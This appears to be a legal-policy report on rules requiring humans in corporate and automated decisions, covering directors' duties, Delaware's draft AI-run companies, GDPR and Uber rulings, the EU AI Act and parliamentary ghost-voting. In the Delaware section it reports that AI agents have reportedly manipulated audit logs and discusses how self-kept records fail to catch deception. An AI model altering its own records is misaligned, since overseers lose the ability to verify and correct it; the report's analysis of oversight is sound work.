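A director who attends in person and repeats a program's answer satisfies all these rules on seats and attendance. She might still breach the duty to exercise independent judgement, which section 173 of the UK Act imposes on every director. A law-firm briefing on Mondaq warns that uncritical reliance on AI output may raise questions under this duty and the duty of reasonable care. The warning also covers directors who use AI in making up their own minds. This is a cautious prediction, and the briefing cites no ruling against a director on this ground.

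Enforcement is a problem even if the prediction is right. Under section 170, directors owe these duties to the company, so a company that accepts a director relaying an AI system's decisions has little reason to sue her. Its shareholders may not object either, as long as the decisions make money. The duty protects the company from a careless director, whereas a human-presence rule might be meant to protect people outside the company, who usually can't enforce the duty.

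South African law sets a similar standard. In a 1980 case involving the Fisheries Development Corporation, a judge explained that directors may rely on information from others but must give it due consideration and exercise their own judgement. Bizcommunity's *King V and the Companies Act* quotes Elani Vogel, a forensics manager, who concludes that humans must make corporate decisions. She bases this on such cases, the Companies Act and the recent King V Code of Corporate Governance.

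The provisions of King V that Vogel cites are narrower than her conclusion. They require clear accountability for the effects of AI, and human oversight and override mechanisms that protect the organisation and its stakeholders. These are controls on an AI system, much like a human-in-the-loop requirement. As she describes them, they set no minimum number of humans for a vote and don't invalidate a decision if nobody used the override.

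Vogel also describes an article from the University of Fort Hare arguing that South African directors may delegate their duties only to a natural or juristic person, and that an AI system is neither. A juristic person is an organisation that the law treats as a person, such as a company. On that reading, directors might still be able to delegate to a company that an AI system runs.

She advises placing human experts between the directors and the AI. The experts would check its output, and the directors would then evaluate what the experts had validated and decide independently. This is a sensible protection against made-up figures, but it also gives another person the chance to pass on an answer without thinking about it, and the directors may be even less likely to question an answer that an expert has approved.

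Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers and employees, or on an outside expert whom the company selected with reasonable care. An AI system is not obviously a "person" with expert competence. But if the finance chief includes its forecast in a report to the board, the provision seems to cover reliance on the report. A director who gets the same forecast from a chatbot on her phone is less clearly protected. Companies therefore have some incentive to put AI advice in official papers, which an inspector can read.

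Some people control a board without sitting on it. UK law calls someone a shadow director if the board habitually follows that person's directions or instructions, and it applies directors' general duties to shadow directors as far as possible. Tax courts face a similar question when they decide who really ran a company.

An AI adviser whose recommendations a board always adopts looks much like a shadow director, but it isn't a person and can't owe duties or pay damages. The shadow director doctrine is more useful against people who act through the adviser. If a majority shareholder writes the system's instructions and the board always follows the system's recommendations, a claimant could argue that the shareholder has been directing the board through the system. That argument is weaker against a software supplier that sells one model to 500 boards and doesn't know what any of them is deciding.

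A claimant would also have to prove that the board habitually followed the system's recommendations. A record of those recommendations alongside the board's votes would help, especially if the board had followed some bad ones, but it would not be conclusive.

### Votes and publicity

AI systems given board seats make news whether or not they have any power. Of the systems described earlier, only SKAI clearly has a vote. Fasken, in an earlier instalment of its series on AI in the boardroom, repeats a claim that AI agents already "sit" on the boards of small, young companies built around AI. Fasken names no company and doesn't say whether the agents vote, so the claim is weak evidence of AI directors.

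SKAI nearly always voted with its human colleagues, so removing its votes would probably have changed few results, if any. This also limits the consequences of the dispute over its appointment. If a court did not count SKAI, a decision would be at risk only if the board had needed SKAI for its majority or quorum.

The test does not cover influence that comes before the vote. An AI observer that drafts the board's papers could affect more decisions than a member that votes with everyone else, and its influence would not appear in the vote count or the register of directors.

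### The UK and Delaware move in opposite directions

In 2015 the UK Parliament passed a ban on corporate directors. Under section 156A of the Companies Act, every director would have to be a natural person, and any other appointment would be void and an offence. Existing corporate directors would cease to be directors a year after the ban took effect. Ministers could allow exceptions by regulation, but every company would still need at least one human director. The ban would close most of the route through service firms. More than ten years later, it is in force only for specified purposes, so the general rule still requires only one human director.

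Delaware may instead create companies that need no human management. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that a subcommittee was preparing a regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial with relaxed rules) to test AI agents in corporate governance. A private lawyer, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, wrote the draft law, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*.

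Each Artificial Intelligence Company would have a single member, who supplies its money, and a manager. The draft defines the manager as an AI agent, meaning software that makes decisions and acts on them without routine human supervision. The general part of the draft allows a human member, but only organisations may apply to the trial, and the applicant must become the member. During the trial, therefore, no individual could be the direct owner from the start, although news reports describe the member as a person or a company.

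| Company | Humans required among those who manage it | If the requirement is not met |
|---|---|---|
| UK company today | One director | The government may order an appointment |
| UK company under the full ban | Every director, apart from permitted exceptions | The appointment is void and an offence |
| Delaware corporation | Every director | A board without enough validly appointed directors has no quorum |
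| Delaware AI company under the draft | None | Not applicable |

The draft requires an AI company to have an AI manager, the reverse of a rule requiring a human. If the company loses its AI manager, the member must run the business and appoint a new AI agent within 30 days. A court may dissolve a company that goes 30 days without one.

The draft requires humans for some tasks, but not for making the company's decisions. The member needs a human representative, and the applicant must name a human contact. The company also needs a registered agent, a business that receives legal papers, including lawsuits, on its behalf. The agent must have a human officer who is generally present at its Delaware office during working hours.

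People also keep the power to intervene in the company or stop it, though these powers don't give them a say in each decision. The member can dissolve the company or change the AI agent, and applicants must swear that they can shut the agent down. The secretary of state can suspend a trial and order the company to dissolve on reasonable suspicion of a violation.

The committee that admits companies to the trial would have ten voting members, some of them officials such as the attorney general and the rest appointed. Six members would have to approve any official action, however many attend. This is stricter than the rule for an ordinary Delaware board of ten, which could act with four votes if six directors attended.

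The draft relies heavily on records instead of human approval. The AI manager must document every action in a signed record, and the member must keep the relevant records for at least two years after the trial. Officials may inspect them, but the public may not. Fasken points out that AI agents have reportedly manipulated audit logs, and asks how anyone could verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence. A log that the manager writes about itself is useful for finding mistakes, but much less useful for finding deception unless the manager cannot alter or omit entries.

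The trial would last 30 months, with up to 24 months for each test, and the law would expire after 36 months unless the legislature extended it. Banking is the only excluded business. The secretary of state would set a minimum amount of capital, and if the company met it, the member would generally not be liable for the company's debts or conduct. This protection would not cover members who use the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or who let it do business outside its stated purpose when they knew or should have known.

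When courts need to establish what a company knew or intended, they usually look to its people. The draft would instead presume that an AI agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and design, and intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts. These presumptions might settle who pays for a harmful contract, but they do less to prevent one. Critics cited by Fasken emphasise that human managers also fear losing their jobs or going to prison, and those threats don't deter an AI agent. The member still has money at risk, but that risk is limited if the company meets its capital requirement.

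Supporters want to learn how autonomous businesses behave before lawmakers write permanent rules, according to Spotlight Delaware. In Fortune, the two main backers add that a legal identity gives victims a defined target for damages, but ordinary companies with human directors already give them one. Andrew Baker, a law professor quoted in TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*, expects a liability shield that is too generous and lacks a well-developed reason.

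In late October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House oversight committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents going back to January 2025, including internal AI chat logs, by 9 November. Comer is concerned that the proposal could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts, and that hidden interests could use the rules to shut out competitors. According to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), Delaware had paid $10,000 in September to the company behind Norm Ai, whose chief executive announced the proposal with the secretary of state. Meyer questioned the timing of the letter, just before an election.

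Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, shares some of Comer's doubts and thinks the liability protection would encourage companies to use riskier models. But he also worries that the federal government could take over corporate law, which he says could kill Delaware's incorporation business. If a rule requiring humans at meetings were federal, companies at least could not escape it by moving to another state.

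Delaware's legislature returns in January 2027. The draft needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it includes a $1,000 annual tax on each AI company.

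## When human involvement counts under laws on automated decisions

Company law mostly controls who holds a board seat, and a director who repeats a chatbot's answers can satisfy it. Courts and regulators applying laws on automated decisions about individuals must also judge whether a person took any real part in the decision. Legislators wrote these laws for decisions such as refusing loans and blocking accounts, so they are only an analogue for rules on board meetings. But they offer the most detailed legal account so far of when a human who is present does not count as involved.

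### Why "solely" invites a token human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still automate the decision if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

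The word "solely" makes Article 22 cheap to avoid. Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 applications a day. Article 22 applies if the software sends out the refusals itself, but if an employee clicks "confirm" on each one, the lender can argue that a person was involved and that it no longer applies. At ten seconds a click, this costs the lender less than three hours of wages a day.

Human review also appears in Article 22 as a remedy. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written with the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes review that determines whether a decision is solely automated from review that a company must carry out to comply with the law. If an employee reviews a loan application before the lender refuses it, the refusal can fall outside Article 22, whereas a review after the refusal, at the applicant's request, is part of the protection that Article 22 gives. A human quorum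 works like the earlier review, since humans have to take part before the decision counts, and it creates the same temptation to supply people who do nothing.

In 2019 the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summed up the existing guidance: reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation, and they need the "authority and competence" to go against it. The ICO also wanted organisations to watch for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the law might treat their decisions as solely automated. On this view, a reviewer's agreement with the system would not by itself make a decision solely automated, but the organisation would need other evidence that the reviewer had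 assessed the output.

### How courts looked behind the human

The clearest ruling on token human review came from a dispute between drivers and two ride-hailing companies, Uber and Ola Cabs. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers wanted to know how the companies' algorithms had managed, fined and dismissed them. Uber answered that its employees had reviewed the software's findings, and the court of first instance in Amsterdam accepted that answer.

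In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in three linked judgments. The court found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act" and treated the decisions as solely automated, according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who had assisted the drivers' side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that there had been no personal contact with the deactivated drivers. The court also refused to let the companies rely on trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

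The court therefore judged the reviewers by what they did, and employing them did not in itself help Uber. Another company would still struggle to tell from the ruling how much review is enough, because the court based its finding on the facts of Uber's process and set no minimum time per case or minimum share of recommendations that reviewers must reject.

In December 2023, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, looked instead at the machine's influence in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for her data, it gave her her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

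If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed her a useful explanation, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender generally wouldn't know how the agency had arrived at the score. The CJEU instead treated the score itself as the decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, and the CJEU considered this enough to give the score a "determining role". It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the rule applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

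A careful bank could pass the Amsterdam court's test and still fall under the SCHUFA ruling. For example, its loan officers might read every file for half an hour and then refuse nearly everyone with a low score. Their work is more than symbolic, but the score may still determine the result. The SCHUFA approach requires evidence about outcomes, which an outsider can collect more easily than the evidence the Amsterdam approach requires about the officers, such as their instructions and what they looked at.

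Outcomes can mislead, though. Suppose a bank's loan officers would refuse 95 of 100 applicants with poor agency scores without seeing those scores, and 97 after seeing them. The scores have changed very little, but a statistician who saw only the 97 refusals might conclude that the scores determined everything. The CJEU didn't have to address this problem because it took the banks' heavy reliance on the score as given, and it set no percentage threshold.

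### What makes involvement meaningful

The UK has since put the courts' concern into statute. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the change has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define this phrase, but it requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's traits or behaviour.

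A minister can fill this gap with regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement, if both houses of Parliament approve. Such regulations could settle borderline cases quickly, but they could also declare that a click counts as meaningful involvement.

The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, so an officer who ignores that opportunity is still enough to keep a decision out of the category. If a human-presence rule copied this wording, five directors who received the papers but paid no attention at the meeting would satisfy it. Police forces can also delay human involvement. Where telling a suspect about an automated decision would obstruct an investigation, for example, they may skip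 the usual safeguards as long as they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

The test for human involvement matters less under the UK Act than under the GDPR, because the Act restricts solely automated decisions mainly where they use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. A company may leave most other significant decisions to software if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in evidence to Parliament that the bill removed the right to meaningful human involvement in significant decisions, except where sensitive data are used.

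The change may at least make token human involvement less common, because a company that can provide the safeguards no longer gains much by pretending that a person decided. A human-presence rule would not let companies use safeguards instead. Decisions made without the required humans would be invalid, so companies would have a stronger incentive to fake human involvement than they now have in the UK.

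ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), gives the most detailed account of the UK test. Under the draft, a human must apply the criteria every time the organisation makes a decision about a person. Checking a sample of cases isn't enough, since nobody would look at the rest. Typing in the data doesn't count, and neither does designing the system, which happens long before any decision about a particular person. But a manager who reviews an employee's clocking-in record and then decides to issue a warning is meaningfully involved, even though software flagged the lateness.

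The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, describes how employers fell short. Most believed their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at candidates' scores on a dashboard and selected people by hand. But the regulator frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring candidates at all. In its case study, the software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats those rejections as solely automated.

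One manager can therefore be meaningfully involved in accepting one candidate but not in rejecting the next. An inspector who watched only the green candidates would conclude that the process worked well. The regulator doesn't say how many employers had this problem, so its findings are better evidence of how the failure happens than of how often it happens.

The Dutch data-protection authority issued its own draft in March 2025. It expects the human to have real authority to overrule the system and to use that authority when warranted, according to Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The second requirement makes the standard stricter and harder to check. A job description may show that a reviewer can overrule the system, but an inspector would need something like a seeded test to find out whether she does so when she should.

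California's privacy regulator has written a shorter test into binding rules on automated decision-making technology. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that use the technology for significant decisions, such as those on lending, housing or employment, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the relevant part. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision-maker, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis.

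| Element | UK regulator's draft guidance | California's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority to make or change the decision based on the person's own analysis |
| Competence | Training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Knowledge of how to interpret and use the output |
| Information | The relevant data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information |
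| Time | Review before the decision takes effect, while the person can still change it | No separate requirement |
| Records | A record of how the human was involved | None in the definition of human involvement |

Neither test sets a minimum time for thinking. The UK draft's timing requirement covers only when the review happens, so a reviewer who comes in early but spends four seconds on a case has met it, though she would struggle to show that she had considered the relevant data. A fixed minimum would be easy to enforce but almost as easy to evade, since a reviewer could leave a file open without reading it. The requirement to keep records is probably the most useful one for an inspector, but California's definition lacks it.

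The UK criteria may still change. The regulator's consultation ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and final guidance was due that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. A code of practice that courts must take into account is not expected to take effect until 2027.

### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

None of these tests requires more than one human. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does, for one narrow use.

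Most of Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns the design of high-risk AI systems. Makers must build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A maker could comply with all of this and still sell the system to a company whose staff never overrule it. However, a separate provision requires companies that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

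Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people by, for example, comparing faces from a camera with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who she claims to be, such as a passport gate that compares a traveller's face with her passport photo.

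This is the closest thing in AI law to a human-presence rule, and it is stricter than a quorum in one respect. Either person can block the identification by declining to confirm it, whereas a director who votes no may lose. The system has no vote, so the two people don't need to outvote it.

The word "separately" also matters. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm a false match 1% of the time. Now suppose that the second reviewer copies the first half of the time and judges independently otherwise. The two then confirm 5.5% of false matches:

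0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055

Most of the benefit of a second reviewer is lost. Even reviewers who never speak to each other look at the same blurred photograph, so they will probably make the same mistakes more often than they would if their errors were independent.

The Act makes the pair easier to audit than most human reviewers, because the system's logs must identify the people who verified each result. According to the Act's preamble, the two may come from different organisations, one of them may be the person operating the system, and automatically recording their separate verifications in the logs could be enough. These allowances keep the burden low. But a log showing that two accounts confirmed a match 30 seconds apart does not prove that two people looked at it.

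The requirement for two people doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border authorities are among the most obvious users of remote identification, so in some countries the rule may mainly bind other organisations, such as stadium operators.

The rule doesn't apply yet either. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including remote biometric identification, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Companies that breach these duties will then risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

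### Decisions reserved to people

Some laws forbid software to make certain decisions at all, rather than setting how much a person must contribute to them. There are examples in US health insurance. A California law in force since January 2025 bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. Wilful violation by a health plan is a crime.

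An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 regulates the reviewer's judgement more directly. Before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, its medical director must review the denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. This comes close to prohibiting relayed decisions, but the word "solely" appears here too and may allow a director to glance at the patient's chart and then agree with the recommendation.

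The Arizona law restricts denials and leaves software free to approve care. A drafter could define a company's reserved decisions in the same way, for instance by requiring humans to authorise a mass dismissal but not a pay rise. This would keep people involved where a mistake does the most harm and save their time elsewhere. However, software that may approve but not refuse could in effect refuse a request by leaving it unanswered, which is presumably why California's law covers delays.

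The most serious decision reserved for humans is the use of nuclear weapons. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions in carrying out such decisions. Both are statements of policy that set no penalty, and no outside inspector can check compliance. But they cover the information that reaches the president as well as the order itself, and most rules that reserve decisions for humans neglect that information.

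### What courts and regulators have enforced

Nearly all of the enforcement in this area that is relevant to token humans involves one company.

| Date | Authority | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Amsterdam District Court | Uber dismissed UK drivers by solely automated decisions | Order to reinstate them |
| April 2023 | Amsterdam Court of Appeal | Human reviews of Uber's dismissals were symbolic | Order to explain the decisions |
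| October 2023 | Amsterdam District Court | Uber had not complied with the order for two drivers | €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day |
| August 2026 | Dutch data-protection authority | Uber blocked drivers by fully automated decisions | Fine of €824,990,000, under appeal |

The earliest order came closest to the remedy that a human-presence rule would need. *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021) reports that the court concluded the dismissals fell under Article 22 and should be nullified. The order is a weak precedent because it was a default judgment, given without a defence from Uber.

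The Court of Appeal found that Uber's human review was symbolic, but this finding led to no fine for the reviews themselves. Uber had to give the drivers enough information to understand the decisions, including the factors it had considered and their overall weighting, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, an account by the drivers' union ADCU. The payments listed in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) were penalties for not providing that information.

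The much larger fine of 2026 concerned decisions that, in the regulator's view, involved no human at all. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how Uber's systems temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud or rated too low by customers. If the low ratings persisted, the deactivation became permanent. The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations and calls the fine disproportionate, pointing out that it deactivated 126 drivers across Europe over low ratings in 2021.

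The heaviest sanction was thus for the alleged violation that is easiest to prove. There are no known fines for a purely symbolic review, as opposed to a missing one. A company deciding whether to hire token reviewers might reasonably conclude that they still offer some protection.

Even in the easy case, the fine came six years after more than 170 drivers complained through a human-rights group in 2020, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator. Uber says it stopped the automated fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). A board decision discovered after a similar delay would be very hard to undo.

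A fine of this size could still deter companies if regulators caught only 2% of violations. The expected penalty would be about €16.5 million, which is more than most companies would save by using token reviewers. But courts often reduce or overturn large privacy fines after years of appeals, so the true expected penalty is lower.

There is little enforcement to report elsewhere. In its recruitment report, the UK regulator told employers either to involve people meaningfully in every decision or to apply the safeguards for automated ones, and it announced no fines. The AI Act's two-person rule and California's rules on automated decisions have not yet reached their compliance dates. There are no known published penalties under the California or Arizona insurance laws, though both laws are new.

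### From one reviewer to a meeting

A driver who loses her account knows it and has a right to ask why. Every enforcement action against Uber began with people like her. A manager dismissed by a board might have the same right if software played a large enough part in the decision. A decision to close a factory or buy a rival isn't about an individual in this sense, and the people it harms usually can't demand to see how the board reached it. A human-presence rule would therefore need either an inspector who can act without a complaint or a right for employees and other outsiders to start an inquiry.

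The test of authority also needs changing, because a single director usually can't alter a board's decision. If the test applied to each director separately, every board that decides by majority would fail it, including boards without AI members. It makes more sense to ask whether the humans at the meeting could have changed the outcome by voting together. Three humans facing a bloc of four AI members would fail this test, however carefully they had read the papers.

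The requirements on competence, information, time and records need less adaptation. Directors can receive an AI system's recommendation and the data behind it before the company places any orders. The minutes can record what each director examined and objected to. They could be fabricated, especially if an AI system wrote them, but they would give an inspector specific claims to check.

Applying the SCHUFA approach to a board would mean examining how strongly the directors draw on an AI system's recommendations. Agreement between the directors and the system is weaker evidence of reliance than it would be at a bank, because both may be approving what management proposes. Meetings in which the system and management disagreed are therefore the informative ones.

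Two-person verification is harder to transfer to a board, because directors are supposed to talk to one another. A board could adopt part of it by having each human director write down a provisional view before the discussion and before seeing how the AI members intend to vote. An inspector would then have some evidence of what each director thought independently, provided that the director hadn't asked a chatbot to write it.

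The largest difference is that a board often sets a policy instead of deciding a case. Under the UK regulator's draft guidance, a human has made the decision if a business chooses in advance which payment cards to accept and software then applies that rule. If the software evaluates people and judges who is a good risk, the system has made the decision, even though people designed and installed it. Similarly, a board that bars suppliers without a fire-safety certificate has itself decided thousands of future cases, while one that tells its software to choose "suitable" suppliers has only delegated those decisions to the software.

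A human quorum at the policy meeting therefore can't replace human review of the cases that follow. Even if five directors spent a day in January carefully examining a hiring tool before approving it, the tool's rejection of an applicant in June would still be solely automated.

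## How presence rules have been enforced against human stand-ins

Members of parliaments were voting for absent colleagues long before an AI system could pose as a director. Parliaments have tried to stop them with fingerprint readers, voting buttons that require two hands, and criminal charges. Courts have had to decide what counts as being present and what to do about decisions made without enough members. Attendance is easier to enforce in a parliament than on a company's video call, because members vote in one hall, where a camera can film a stand-in and rivals gain by exposing one. A remedy that failed in a parliament is therefore unlikely to work on a company board, and even one that worked might fail there.

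### Voting for an absent neighbour

In many parliaments, a member votes by inserting a card or pressing a button at her desk. If the system doesn't check who is voting, a neighbour can vote for her as well as for himself.

The temptation to stand in for an absent member is strongest where a bill needs a fixed number of votes. Pennsylvania's constitution requires a majority of all elected lawmakers to pass a bill, according to Spotlight PA (2024), so a supporter's absence has the same effect as a vote against it. Under such a rule, a bill in a 100-member chamber needs 51 votes. If 60 members are present and 47 of them support the bill, it is four votes short, and someone can pass it by pressing the buttons at four empty desks. A rule requiring five humans at a meeting creates the same temptation when only four attend.

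Italians call members who vote for absent colleagues *pianisti*, or pianists. In March 2009 the lower house of Italy's parliament, the Chamber of Deputies, introduced a system that required deputies to press a finger on an electronic reader during each vote. It cost €450,000, or about €700 for each of the 630 deputies. In exchange for attending votes, deputies also got longer coffee and lunch breaks from the speaker, Gianfranco Fini, of an hour a day and two hours on Wednesdays, as The Florentine's *Changes at Palazzo Chigi* (2009) reported.

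But deputies didn't have to give their fingerprints, and 19 refused, according to the NZ Herald. One of them, Paolo Guzzanti, condemned the pianists but called the solution worse than the problem. If neighbours could vote for all 19, they could turn a defeat by 300 votes to 311 into a victory by 319 to 311.

Three days after the system came into force, two deputies voted for absent neighbours as well as themselves, Blitz Quotidiano reported, and Fini threatened to suspend repeat offenders. Later, the voting light of a deputy, Antonio Angelucci, was on although he wasn't in the chamber. Blitz Quotidiano explained that because Angelucci had never given his fingerprints, a card left in the slot was enough to register him. Rosy Bindi, who was presiding, annulled the vote and asked the deputy beside Angelucci's empty seat to take the card out. The deputy ignored her, and an usher eventually removed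 it.

In a later parliament, the centre-right PdL group decided that its deputies would not give fingerprints, according to Blitz Quotidiano. In May 2015, six years after the fingerprint readers arrived, an usher caught a deputy voting for colleagues in a secret ballot on a new electoral law (Blitz Quotidiano, 2015).

The fingerprint readers probably did make it harder to vote on behalf of deputies who had enrolled. Nobody seems to have counted the deputies who voted for absent colleagues before and after 2009, so we can't say how much the practice fell. Voluntary enrolment clearly failed, because the deputies most likely to want a stand-in could refuse to give their fingerprints. A company could avoid this mistake by making enrolment a condition of appointment, much as the UK now forbids people to act as directors before they have verified their identity.

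### Two hands and a criminal charge

Ukraine had the same problem, which people there call button-pressing. According to UNIAN (2021), parties of every kind voted with absent members' cards to form majorities as alliances shifted.

Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, passed a law in December 2019 banning members from voting for one another. In February 2021 prosecutors notified a member that they suspected him of breaking the ban, the first such notice in the country's history, according to the parliament's press release *Impersonal voting must disappear from the Parliament of Ukraine forever* (2021). By May 2021 a lawmaker was facing trial for voting three times in place of an absent colleague, according to UNIAN's *piano voting* page. The votes were cast on 21 February 2020, so the case took 15 months to reach that stage, even though the voting was public and had many witnesses.

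The parliament also made smaller changes. Dmytro Razumkov, then the speaker, said staff had switched off spare voting desks under the balcony and would install four more cameras. According to the Verkhovna Rada, the cameras were needed because the voting system could not identify the desk where a card was used.

On 2 March 2021, members of Ukraine's Verkhovna Rada began voting with a touch button. A member has ten seconds to press the voting button with one hand while holding a sensor with the other, and the two are too far apart for one hand to reach both. The Agency for Legislative Initiatives' *What to Do with "Button Pushing" in the Verkhovna Rada?* points out that this leaves no hand free to vote at a neighbour's desk. It adds that Kyiv's city council has detected no button pushing since it began using touch buttons in 2015.

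This is the best result for any of these remedies, but it's weak evidence. A council can miss cases, and its report of none comes from people recommending the technology. In the national parliament, Razumkov was already calling the practice "almost non-existent" in January 2021, according to the Verkhovna Rada (2021). If he was right, the new law, the cameras or the switched-off desks had mostly ended it before any member touched a sensor. The button's physical design is a better reason than its record to expect it to work.

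The button doesn't identify who presses it, so a member could sit at an absent colleague's desk and vote there with both hands. But she couldn't then vote at her own desk, so the chamber can't record more votes than it has people voting, which is most of what a quorum rule requires. The button also avoids the Italian problem, because it uses no personal data and members have nothing to enrol.

### Legislatures that tolerate absence

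Texas lawmakers ignored a rule against casting votes for other members. Ken Herman, a journalist, said in CBS News' *It's Not Really A Scandal Until It Is* that absent members had authorised most of these votes. But in 1991, colleagues voted for a Houston-area lawmaker who couldn't have authorised it, because he had died that day before he was due at the capitol.

In 2007 an Austin television station filmed members of the Texas House competing to press one another's voting buttons. After a public outcry, the House installed ten fingerprint-activated voting stations in the lounge and near the walkways, so a member who had briefly left her desk no longer had an excuse for letting a colleague vote for her. But the stations were optional, and the desk buttons still worked for anyone who could reach them. Copelin (2008), in *New House voting technology may not end ghost voting*, doubted from the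 start that the stations would solve the problem. CBS News later described ghost voting as "alive and well" and noted that the official video stream showed only the podium during votes.

Tennessee's House, by contrast, let members vote for colleagues who were on a short break, for example to eat or to meet a constituent, according to PolitiFact. The speaker could suspend this by declaring the chamber "under the rule", which required all members to be at their desks. This is a simple version of reserved decisions, with presence required only for the votes that matter most. But the speaker could avoid having to count members by never making the declaration.

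Tennessee's expense accounts also recorded attendance. Members recorded as present at a roll call automatically received $174 in daily expenses, even if a colleague had pressed the button for them. After a television report, Lois DeBerry, a representative from Memphis, acknowledged that she had been away on one such day and paid the money back. Companies could deliberately tie pay to attendance by requiring directors to certify that they attended in person before collecting their fees. A director who sent a substitute and collected the fee would then be making a false claim for money, which prosecutors and auditors already know how to handle.

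FindLaw reported that Pennsylvania's voting machines were so primitive that members could vote while absent, without a colleague's help, by rigging them with bubblegum or a paperclip. One lawmaker's admission that he had rigged his machine led to an ethics investigation in the mid-2000s. The state House kept its ban on absent voting until 2020, when it allowed remote votes because of the pandemic, and in 2024 Spotlight PA saw no sign that the House would end the practice. The state Senate had long let members vote while away on official business, and one senator did so from a trade mission to Taiwan.

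Members of the US House of Representatives used to lend their electronic voting cards to colleagues, sometimes to avoid having to change clothes in the gym and rush to the floor. In 1980, according to Wolfensberger, the committee on standards recommended a rule against members authorising others to vote for them. In 2020, during the pandemic, the House allowed absent members to vote by proxy.

These legislatures ended the evasion partly by permitting what members had already been doing. That may be reasonable when the purpose of attendance is to record each member's position, because a colleague who follows instructions can do that accurately. FindLaw asked whether requiring presence still held representatives accountable or was merely an anachronism. A human-presence rule is harder to relax in this way, because if its purpose is to make sure that humans decide, a general permission to send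 AI substitutes abolishes it.

### What counts as being present

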